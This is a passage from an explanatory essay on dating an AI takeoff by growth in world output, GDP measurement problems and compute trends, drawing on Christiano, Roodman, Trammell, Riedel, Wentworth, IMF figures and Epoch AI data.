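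David Roodman used the same kind of long-run data to build a model in which growth tends to speed up as output rises. A smooth curve of this type reaches infinity on a definite date because each doubling takes less time than the last. If successive doublings took 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, output would become infinite after 40 years. No real economy can do this, so the date is better read as the point by which the historical pattern must have broken down. Roodman's model also includes random variation, so its date of 2047 is only the median of a range of futures. Kokotajlo estimated from the model's chart that output on the median path would reach ten times its 2019 level around 2040, and that there was about a 20% chance of output being nearly infinite by then.

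Curves like this usually describe a slow takeoff. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling starts as long as that fraction is at least a quarter. Davidson's figures imply historical fractions of around 0.4, so someone who extends the past trend should expect Christiano's order of events.

But the model is a poor guide to the date. Growth was faster than it predicted before 1970 and has been slower since, so the date at which it predicts infinite output has been getting later for decades. Kokotajlo would not use it to forecast AI, although he thinks it helps to rebut claims that an explosion in growth would be inconsistent with history. If he had to use it, he would make its median date much later and widen the range.

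### A world with two sectors

Christiano's criterion can turn on how fast the AI part of the economy grows, and a small model shows where the line falls. As before, world output is the sum of what AI produces and everything else. AI starts with a share *s* of output and multiplies by *g* each year, while the rest grows at 3%. If output starts at 1, then after *t* years:

output = *s* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> + (1 − *s*) × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup>

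Suppose AI starts at 1% of world output and triples every year (200% growth), while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. World growth in any year is then the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output at the start of that year.

| Year | AI's share of output at the start | World growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 42% |
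| 5 | 42% | 86% |
| 6 | 68% | 137% |

If the intervals can start at any moment instead of only at the turn of the year, the first four-year doubling runs from about year 0.1 to year 4.1. The first one-year doubling starts at about year 4.3, when AI produces roughly as much as everything else. The four-year doubling ends about two months before that, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

In a reply to Michael Dickens's *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano explains this without the algebra. If AI output equals human output and then triples in a year, the total goes from 2 to 4, so the economy doubles in that year. Four years before the two were equal, at the same growth rate, AI output was 1/81 as large, so the total was about 1. The economy therefore roughly doubled in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and growth in human output makes up the small shortfall.

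The next table shows results for different AI growth rates and starting sizes. Each pair of figures gives the year when the first four-year doubling ends and the year when the first one-year doubling starts. The calculation assumes that AI was already growing at the same rate before year 0.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI starts at 1% of output | AI starts at 0.1% of output | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
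| 2 | 6.7, never | 10.2, never | Slow |
| 3 | 4.1, 4.3 | 6.2, 6.4 | Slow |
| 4 | 3.2, 2.9 | 4.9, 4.6 | Fast |
| 5 | 2.8, 2.2 | 4.2, 3.7 | Fast |

If AI output only doubles each year, the world economy can never double in one year, because the rest of it grows more slowly. A takeoff counts as fast rather than slow if the AI sector multiplies by more than about 3.2 a year, or 3.0 if the rest of the economy does not grow.

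The AI sector's starting share of the economy does not change the test's result. A sector that starts ten times smaller and triples each year needs about 2.2 more years to reach the same size relative to the rest of the economy, and it follows the same path from there. Both doublings happen 2.2 years later and stay two months apart. The present size of the AI sector is hard to pin down, so it helps that the result depends much more on the sector's growth rate.

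### Why steady AI progress can look sudden in output

As Dickens points out, AI may barely affect total output until shortly before it dominates, because each sector's growth is weighted by its share of output. An AI sector that triples every year adds about 0.2 percentage points to growth when it makes up 0.1% of output, which is too little to notice, and about 39 when it makes up 20%. It can take many years to grow from 0.001% to 1% of the economy, and then only about four more to reach 40%.

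Dickens finds it a little hard to describe a plausible scenario in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. Christiano finds it very easy to imagine AI systems adding trillions of dollars of value before then, because one can list enough uses to reach that total or extend current growth for five to ten years. He suspects that people who find this hard to imagine expect transformative AI in the 2020s, whereas he thinks the 2030s are most likely.

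The example adds the two sectors together, which treats AI as a perfect substitute for human work. How far to trust it depends mainly on whether that is right. If people and AI are more productive together than apart, AI raises output earlier and the takeoff is slower. Christiano thinks even a modest effect of this kind would slow the takeoff significantly. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that one source of it, the difference between the short tasks AI can do and the long ones people can do, would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thinks the effect is small enough to ignore, but says he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind about that.

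Christiano also expects shortages of computers and other equipment to slow AI progress, since doubling the number of researchers does not double the research they produce. But companies may use much of their AI to improve AI. If half of it went into research, progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The growth factor would then rise instead of staying at 3, making a fast takeoff more likely.

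Overall he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but most of that probability is in worlds close to the line between slow and fast, so the label is less informative than it sounds. Living through a world where AI multiplies by 3.1 a year would be almost the same as living through one where it multiplies by 3.3, yet only the second counts as fast. He also thinks the label may depend on how accountants value research done by AI inside AI companies. The gap between the two doublings, or the ratio of successive doubling times, is more informative than the label.

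### Reading the official figures

World output figures are usually annual, unlike the smooth curves in these examples, so they cannot be used for a test that depends on a difference of two months. With only year-end figures for the tripling example, the four-year doubling ends at year 5 and the one-year doubling also starts at year 5, so whether one came before the other depends on how "before" is interpreted.

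Statisticians also need time to publish. The year-end figure for year 5, the first to show the four-year doubling, might appear a few months into year 6. By then the first one-year doubling, which ran from year 4.3 to year 5.3, would be over. Many governments publish quarterly figures for their own economies, which would shorten the delay, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose world figures most commentators use, issues its full outlook only twice a year.

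Estimates of past growth also change. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth in 2025 at 3.2%. The IMF's estimate for 2025 had risen to 3.4% by April 2026, according to China Daily's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), and to 3.5% by October. A revision of 0.3 percentage points is irrelevant to a 10% threshold, but an AI sector with 0.15% of world output would add about that much to growth by tripling in a year, so revisions could hide the earliest effect of such a sector.

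Rebounds from recessions can cause false alarms. Gulf News' *World economy near its breaking point, IMF cautions* (2026) reports IMF forecasts that Saudi Arabia's economy will shrink by 3.3% in 2026, during the war in the Middle East, and grow by 7.9% in 2027. Taken alone, 2027 would look like a boom, but output would rise by only 4.3% over the two years, or about 2% a year. Comparing each year with the highest earlier level, instead of with the year before, avoids this problem. One Metaculus question takes this approach and is about the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. The four-year criterion is much less vulnerable, since output would have to collapse enormously before a rebound could double it in four years.

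### World output or the leading country's

An AI boom would probably begin in the countries that build and adopt AI first, so world output would grow more slowly than output in those countries. Suppose US output grew by 30% in a year while output in the rest of the world grew by 3%. The United States makes up about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so world output would grow by about 10%. After adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, the US share is only about 15%, and world growth would be about 7%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) uses the price adjustment for its headline figure and reports growth at market exchange rates in a separate table. By the headline measure, this boom would fall short of a 10% threshold for world growth even though US growth had reached 30%.

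A single country's growth is harder to interpret, though. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports a forecast of 7% for India, a rate that would double its economy in about ten years. Growth that fast is nearly always catch-up, as a poorer country adopts technology that others already have, rather than a takeoff. The same rate in the United States, where the forecast is 2.3%, would be much stronger evidence of a takeoff, because there is no richer economy of its size to copy. A small country could also grow very quickly by hosting data centres or selling chips. It seems best to watch the largest advanced economies for early signs and to use the world total to decide whether the takeoff has become global.

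The IMF's account shows that AI is already affecting economies unevenly. Thirty-two economies account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 six months earlier. The IMF says growth is shifting between countries according to how much the war hurts them and how much they gain from demand for AI equipment.

### How far the world is from each threshold

In October 2026 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The 2026 forecast is below the IMF's average of 3.7% for 2000–2019 (NCB Capital Markets, *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*, 2026).

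| Test | Growth it requires | Compared with 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles in eight years | about 9% a year for eight years | 3 times |
| One year of 10% growth | 10% | 3 times |
| Output doubles in four years | about 19% a year for four years | 6 times |
| One year of 30% growth | 30% | 10 times |
| Cotra's tenfold acceleration | about 31% a year, if people used the AI wherever it was profitable | 10 times |
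| Output doubles in one year | 100% | 32 times |

No test based on observable output shows a takeoff, or anything near one. Cotra's criterion, however, could be met before output responded, because it requires only that the right software exist.

The war has pushed growth below its underlying rate. Global Times reports an IMF estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, took about 0.3 percentage points off growth in 2026. Adding them back gives only 3.4%. AI spending is raising growth, but Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that the IMF says it remains to be seen whether that demand will lead to faster productivity growth. Building data centres raises output while construction lasts, but a takeoff in output would need AI to raise what the rest of the economy can produce.

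The current figures also limit how soon a slow takeoff could happen. Suppose a one-year doubling began in January 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would first have to double over a four-year interval, and the last one that could finish in time runs from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. If the IMF is right about 2026 and 2027, output will grow by only 6.6% over those two years, so it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If the one-year doubling began in January 2032, growth of 19% a year from 2028 would be enough. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030, and expects it to double the economy within a year, should therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, however gradually AI systems improve.

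Forecasters on Metaculus lean slightly towards a slow takeoff. In April 2025 they gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling of gross world product would come before a one-year doubling (*Will there be a complete 4 year interval*, 2018). In September 2025 they gave a 61% chance that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling (*Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling*, 2022).

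But they also gave only a 43% chance that output would double over any four-year interval before 2050. That is hard to reconcile with the 57% if both questions close in 2050, since a slow takeoff by then requires a four-year doubling by then. Different people answered the two questions, and some may have answered the takeoff question by predicting the order of the doublings, whenever they happen. The 57% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a slow takeoff will happen by 2050.

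## Why real GDP can miss an explosion in production

Growth tests such as Christiano's four-year criterion rely on an explosion in production showing up as faster real GDP growth. It probably would, but there are exceptions. Real GDP growth is an average over many goods, and the weight of each good changes as it becomes cheaper. An economy can therefore produce far more of some goods while its measured growth barely changes.

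### How statisticians compute real growth

To get one growth rate for a whole economy, statisticians take the growth in the quantity of each good and weight it by the share of spending that goes on it:

real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good takes 20% of spending and people get 1% more of it, it adds 0.2% to real output. The result depends on which year's prices set the weights. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) illustrates this with an economy that makes only apples and brass, where a new technique makes brass ten times cheaper and people use five times as much of it.

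| | Price of apples | Quantity of apples | Price of brass | Quantity of brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

At year 0 prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At year 1 prices, it grows only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50.

Chain-weighting is the usual compromise. Cahill explains in a teaching article that statisticians calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring periods at the earlier prices and again at the later prices, then take the geometric average. They multiply these averages together to measure growth over longer spans. For apples and brass, the average is the square root of 3 × 1.36, so output roughly doubles. The United States adopted this method in 1996. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, warned that economists unfamiliar with it were very often making mistakes with the new figures.

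### Why abundant goods lose weight

A good's weight in real GDP growth can rise as its price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend more on the good than before. Its weight falls once people have nearly enough of it, because the price then falls faster than the quantity grows. Historically, the spending shares of several important kinds of goods have risen at first and then fallen.

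When productivity grows quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones can take up a growing share of spending until they largely determine how fast the whole economy grows. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, whose best-known example was live music. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a Beethoven piece as it did two centuries ago.

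Suppose people initially spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on personal care. The quantity of manufactured goods doubles every year, while the quantity of care stays the same. Each time manufactured goods double, their price relative to care falls to a quarter of what it was, so spending on them relative to care halves.

| Year | Manufactured goods at the end (start = 1) | Their share of spending at the start | Real GDP growth during the year |
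|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 11% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 6% | 3% |

By the tenth year, people have over a thousand times as many manufactured goods as at the start, but real GDP is growing by 0.1% a year and never reaches twice its starting level.

In this case, GDP is an accurate guide to living standards, because people have nearly all the manufactured goods they want and the shortage of care limits how much better their lives can get. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether factories had begun to multiply their output.

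### Trammell's example of growth after full automation

People who doubt that AI will raise growth very much often cite the Baumol effect. They argue that some work will always need people and will come to dominate spending. The usual reply is that few goods depend on people so completely. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, describes an economy where the effect appears even though machines can make everything.

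It has an old good and a new good. If each person consumes *x* units of the old good and *y* units of the new one, their utility, a number that ranks how much they like what they have, is:

utility = ln(*x*) + *y*

An extra unit of the new good always adds 1 to utility, while an extra unit of the old good adds about 1/*x*, which falls as people have more of it.

At first only the old good exists. Its quantity grows by 2% a year, so GDP does too. When each person has one unit, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible. Both goods cost the same to make, and at that moment an extra unit of either is worth the same.

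Productivity in making both goods then grows at 30% a year for 14 years. A second unit of the old good would be worth less than a unit of the new one, so all the extra capacity goes into the new good. With continuous compounding, the economy can make e<sup>0.3 × 14</sup>, or about 67, units per person by the end. People consume 1 unit of the old good and 66 of the new one, so the old good takes 1/67 of their spending.

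After that, productivity in making the old good grows by 100% a year, and productivity in making the new good stops growing. Each time the quantity of the old good doubles, its price halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67:

measured growth = 1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0% ≈ 1.5% a year

Without the new good, measured growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%. Instead, it ends up lower than before the breakthrough, although the new good makes people much better off.

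The example is less damaging to growth tests than the final growth rate of 1.5% suggests, because GDP grows at 30% a year during the 14 years when people are gaining the new good. An analyst with a 30% threshold would have recognised a takeoff long before growth slowed. GDP growth doesn't reflect the later explosion in production of the old good, which people hardly value by then. Doubling the old good adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to utility. People who already have 66 units of the new good would gain as much from 0.7 more.

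### Riedel's objection

Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's post, argued that the result comes almost entirely from the chosen utility function and has little to do with automation or new goods. Riedel rewrote the example so that people could make both goods from the start, with productivity always growing faster for the old good. People buy only the old good at first, then start buying the other once they have enough. GDP growth falls from the faster rate towards the slower one without any breakthrough. An AI boom that multiplied both rates would not prevent the fall unless it lifted the slower rate above the previous faster rate.

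On this view, growth slows when people reach a particular level of wealth, and there is no reason to expect AI to arrive just as they reach it. Riedel concluded that productivity gains from AI should raise GDP, as past gains usually have.

Trammell called the mechanism "basically Baumol" but disputed that the timing would have to be a coincidence. Technology that can automate everything people now make would probably also create products that nobody would otherwise have developed, and their productivity might grow at very different rates. At 30% annual growth, the economy would also soon be hundreds of times larger, so the change in spending could still matter even if it happened well beyond today's level of wealth. Riedel asked what product would be impossible without full automation, and could think only of a contrived example, paintings of the fully automated economy by human artists.

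Riedel seems right that the example depends on its utility function, since it works only if people tire quickly of the old good and never of the new one. But Trammell claimed only that automation could have this effect, which the example shows. He also said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed automation's direct effect on growth, and that new goods could speed up growth if their own production grew unusually fast.

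### When GDP tracks prosperity

Trammell makes a broader case in an August 2026 essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. He starts with the conditions under which real GDP is a good measure of welfare. Everyone must have the same preferences, and these must not change over time. The preferences must also be homothetic, meaning that the way people divide their spending can depend on prices but not on how rich they are.

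When these conditions hold, we can write utility as a function *U* that doubles when people have twice as much of everything. Shoppers buy each good until its relative price matches the relative value they place on an extra unit. A good's share of spending therefore equals the quantity people have, times the value of an extra unit, divided by *U*. If we multiply each good's share by its growth rate and add up the results, we get exactly the growth rate of *U*. Real output then rises only when people are better off, and its level depends only on what they have now.

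The conditions never hold in practice, since a starving person spends a much larger share of their budget on food than a billionaire does. Without them, real GDP is path-dependent, meaning that its level can depend on the order of events. Suppose that abundant food raises music's share of spending from 10% to 50%, while more music doesn't change food's share. A 10% increase in music then adds 1% to real GDP if it comes before the food boom and 5% if it comes after. Real GDP ends at different levels in the two cases, even though the final quantities of food and music are the same.

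In the essay's main example, people start with only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and their quantity grows by 1% a year once people have a reasonable number of them. People can enjoy only so much of any one good in a day, so as food becomes plentiful they spend more and more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) plot the same example with and without the invention. Utility is higher with string quartets, but real GDP eventually becomes higher without them, and the gap grows without limit. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have exactly as much food as if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP would be permanently lower.

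Trammell accepts that people in countries with higher GDP generally live better, and that GDP and living standards have risen together over the centuries, but he argues that this does not help when comparing possible futures. He imagines a series of goods whose quantities grow by 5%, 2.5%, 1.7% a year and so on, each new good growing more slowly than the last. If people invent *n* of them, long-run growth is 5/*n* percent, so the futures with the most inventions are the best to live in and have the lowest growth. Yet within any one of those futures, the countries with higher GDP would still be the richer ones.

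One reason new goods might grow slowly is that researchers have to divide their effort among more products. Whether new goods do grow slowly is an empirical question, and Trammell notes that semiconductors, a fairly recent invention, have grown much faster than musical performances.

Some evidence suggests that changing spending patterns matter in real data. *Nonparametric measurement of long-run growth in consumer welfare* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2022) adjusts US consumption growth for how the effects of price changes vary with income, and finds a sizable correction for the period after the Second World War. This supports the claim that the standard figures are distorted, but is far from showing that they could hide an explosion in production.

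### Steady growth from goods that each explode

A second model in the essay addresses part of Riedel's objection, because it treats all goods alike. Each good becomes easier to make at an accelerating rate until it is free. Goods reach that point one after another, and people can only enjoy a limited amount of each. They spend all their money on goods that are still scarce but close to becoming free. The closer a good is to becoming free, the faster its output grows and the smaller its share of spending. These two effects cancel exactly, and GDP grows at a constant 400% per unit of time.

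Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) also explains stable GDP growth with a constant flow of new goods.

The model explains steady growth better than it explains how GDP could miss a takeoff. The 400% figure depends on how quickly goods become free. If they took a hundred times longer, growth would be 4%, and an AI boom that made every good arrive a hundred times sooner would raise it back to 400%. GDP would miss the boom only if AI changed which goods people invent, not just how soon they arrive.

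Trammell reasons that robots able to build everything, including more robots, would multiply, and the economy would grow with them. He notes that octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so a fast-copying population of machines does not seem physically impossible, and growth could peak at one million to ten million times today's rate. But even at 30% a year, the economy would grow about 700-fold in 25 years, and he says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and new ones.

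His estimate has two parts. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently limits GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If machines can replace everything that matters, he puts the middle half of his estimates for peak growth between 10 times and a trillion times today's rate. That leaves a quarter of the probability below 10 times, so the overall chance of staying at or below that level is:

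1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

If today's growth is about 3%, Trammell's median estimate of peak growth is about 30% a year, which is the threshold in several tests of takeoff. So he thinks there is roughly an even chance that the world economy never grows faster than that. These are personal guesses, and he says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. His estimate also doesn't separate cases where AI has a huge effect that GDP fails to reflect from cases where scarcity actually holds people back.

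### Errors that better statistics could fix

People have long complained that GDP leaves things out. Trammell distinguishes these omissions, which are mostly measurement errors, from the path-dependence problem, which perfect data would not solve.

Free products are the most familiar case. If a company gives away software that people would have paid for, GDP growth leaves out most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a project meant to fill this gap for free goods like Wikipedia and new goods like smartphones. Researchers ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without a product, and use the answers to estimate what it adds to welfare. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the standard problem of new goods if preferences met his conditions, but it would not solve the problem of the string quartets.

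GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, so a meal adds more to GDP when a restaurant cooks it than when a family does. Economists have proposed a broader version of GDP that includes this work. GDP leaves out the weather, health and free time too, though in principle economists could value these by asking people how much they would pay for improvements.

Changes in quality are harder to measure, because a higher price may reflect a better product instead of inflation. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports on two economists at MIT who used AI to read millions of product listings in nearly a century of Sears catalogues. Existing price indexes imply that Americans' consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990. The economists' quality-adjusted estimate is 39-fold.

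That is a very large correction, but spread over 90 years it raises growth from about 2.6% to about 4.2% a year. Errors of this size could delay the date when measured growth crosses 5%, but they could hardly hide growth of 30%. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments for and against such growth, GDP statistics are unlikely to be wrong by enough to hide it. This seems right for free apps and late updates to the list of products, but it does not address Trammell's argument, which applies even when statisticians make no mistakes.

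### Wentworth's argument about smooth curves

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, which seemed far too little to him because his laptop, smartphone and internet connection would each have cost a fortune in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. He attributed the low figure to calculating real GDP with recent prices. Transistors are now so cheap that even an enormous increase in their number adds almost nothing to real GDP, which therefore mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

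Wentworth thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from GDP's smooth growth through many technological revolutions, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI progress will be smooth too. Even after a huge jump in AI capability, some things would remain expensive, such as paintings by old masters, and they would dominate the GDP figures.

Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that statisticians introduced chain-weighting partly to deal with this problem, and that most rich countries now use it. With chain-weighting, a transistor boom in the 1970s counts at 1970s prices, and later price falls do not erase it. Wentworth replied in the post that this does not change his conclusion over long periods, although a boom in one industry can raise chain-weighted growth for a few years until prices have fallen. Those years matter a great deal for dating a takeoff because a growth test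 would detect it then.

Another commenter argued that GDP should give little weight to some dramatic price falls. The price of wine made in 2058 is infinite today and will suddenly become affordable in 2058, but nobody would call that a revolution. If a good matters to people, its price, and therefore its weight in GDP, will stay fairly high as production expands. Wentworth answered that he was not trying to measure welfare. Forecasting how abruptly AI will advance does not require knowing how much shoppers would pay for it.

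How quickly a new product spreads also affects how much it adds to GDP. One commenter imagined a pill that adds 30 healthy years to people's lives. If it started out expensive and gradually became cheap, GDP would rise considerably, because each price cut would bring in many new buyers while the price was still high. If a company sold it for almost nothing from the first day, it would add little to GDP, and the collapse of much of the healthcare industry could make measured growth negative. So GDP is most likely to miss a technology that arrives suddenly and cheaply, which is how some people expect advanced AI to arrive.

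### Why old prices exaggerate growth

Wentworth suggested valuing today's output at 1960 prices to show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, and future output at today's prices to show how strange the future will look to us. But one product that has become much cheaper can then dominate the total. A transistor cost around $1,000 in 1949, according to Riedel, and the world now makes almost 10<sup>21</sup> of them a year. At the 1949 price, they would be worth about 10<sup>24</sup> dollars, or ten billion times world GDP.

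This happens in less extreme cases too. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes an economy that makes 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges, with spending split equally between them at first. At first-year prices, the economy's growth rate is 5% in the first year and 8.7% after twenty years, and it keeps rising towards 10%. The rate rises even though neither good's production is growing any faster, because computers take a growing share of output at prices that nobody pays any more. In US data, growth valued at 1992 prices rose sharply after 1995 and reached 6.6% in 1998.

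The goods whose output grows fastest also tend to be the ones whose prices are falling. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, explained this when it defended its switch to chain-weighting. Valuing output at old prices therefore systematically overstates growth, and the error gets larger further from the base year. A forecaster who applied a growth test to output at fixed prices could mistake almost any long boom in one industry for a takeoff.

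In reply to Wentworth's suggestion, Trammell imagined that someone found a very cheap way to make caviar and invented a car that ran on it. GDP at this year's prices might then grow enormously, although the world would not look very strange. In his essay, he also describes a world where the oceans have turned into orange juice. The economy would be unimaginably large at old prices, but little would have changed for most people except that they could get free juice at the beach.

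### Indices for particular questions

Riedel and Trammell doubt that any single number can replace GDP, because any measure of how much growth matters depends on what people want. Trammell proposes choosing an index for each question.

For living standards, he suggests an improved version of the index that he and the economist Chad Jones propose in *When GDP Misleads*. It uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they value one statistical life at $13.7 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. How much people will pay to stay alive depends on how good they expect their lives to be, and on how much they value an extra dollar. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to work out how the value of an extra dollar changes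 over time, which gives:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

The result includes the benefits of new goods, cleaner air and anything else that makes life better, and it needs no adjustment for inflation. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the formula gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. By this measure, lifetime utility rose more than fivefold over the period, while conventional methods suggest it only doubled.

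But small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the baseline, it has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe of a period that brought the internet and longer lives. The index is currently too sensitive to show when a takeoff happened.

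Trammell tentatively thinks that real GDP growth may still be a reasonable proxy for how fast the world feels like it is changing. This would be true if people divide their attention among goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. Path-dependence is also less of a problem for this purpose, since the order of events can affect how abrupt a change feels.

He suggests energy consumption as a measure of how quickly civilisation is using up the physical resources available to it, and Riedel also proposed measuring energy use directly. Energy use would rise if robots and data centres multiplied, even if their products became so cheap that they almost vanished from GDP. But it would be a poor guide to AI capability, because better chips and algorithms let developers do far more computation with the same amount of power.

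## Dating a takeoff by growth in chips and computing power

Computing power is a closer measure of AI than energy use, and it avoids most of the problems with prices, because a chip's price doesn't affect how many operations it can do. But forecasters use "compute growth" to mean several quantities that have been growing at very different speeds. Most of the rates below are based on Epoch AI's estimates.

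| Series | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 3 times | 8 months |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Largest data centre, by electrical power | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Compute that developers use to train leading language models | 5 times | 5 months |
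| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Effective compute of the leading training runs | 8 to 13 times | 3 to 4 months |

### Where the figures come from

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, using company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

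In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months, starts in 2022 and so includes that surge. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI found growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019. These figures are compatible because they cover different years and companies, but any quoted doubling time should come with the years it covers.

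Companies cannot use chips until they install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were working by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Cumulative sales tripled during 2025, while annual sales grew 2.7 times. Cumulative sales can keep growing at nearly their old rate for a year or more after new sales slow down, so quarterly sales show a change sooner.

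Epoch AI's researchers measure data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the largest site by power was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than San Diego's average electricity use. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, came next with 946 MW, but it is the largest by computing power, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These rates imply that the number of operations per watt at the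 record sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

Analysts estimate the compute used in a training run by counting the operations that the model's design requires, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

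### Algorithmic efficiency

The other part of effective compute, algorithmic efficiency, is much harder to measure than chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple version uses the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. By 2026, developers could do this with 700 times less compute, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

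The GPT-2 test result is at the fast end of the studies behind *GATE*, whose halving times ranged from 9 to 16 months. Over seven years, halving every 16 months gives a 38-fold improvement, compared with 700-fold in the GPT-2 test. Two analysts with identical chip data could therefore differ by a factor of 18 in their estimates of how much effective compute has grown since 2019.

The choice of task matters even more for the cost of running models. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These declines reflect cheaper chips and changes in profit margins as well as better algorithms, so they are a poor estimate of efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even the GPT-2 figure leaves out improvements in useful abilities, and that efficiency gains may depend on the scale of training.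 They call the growth of efficiency inside AI companies one of the biggest unknowns and want the companies to publish it.

Peak operations per second is also an incomplete measure of hardware, because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for AI agents that work through long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

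### Why rules for world output don't work for compute

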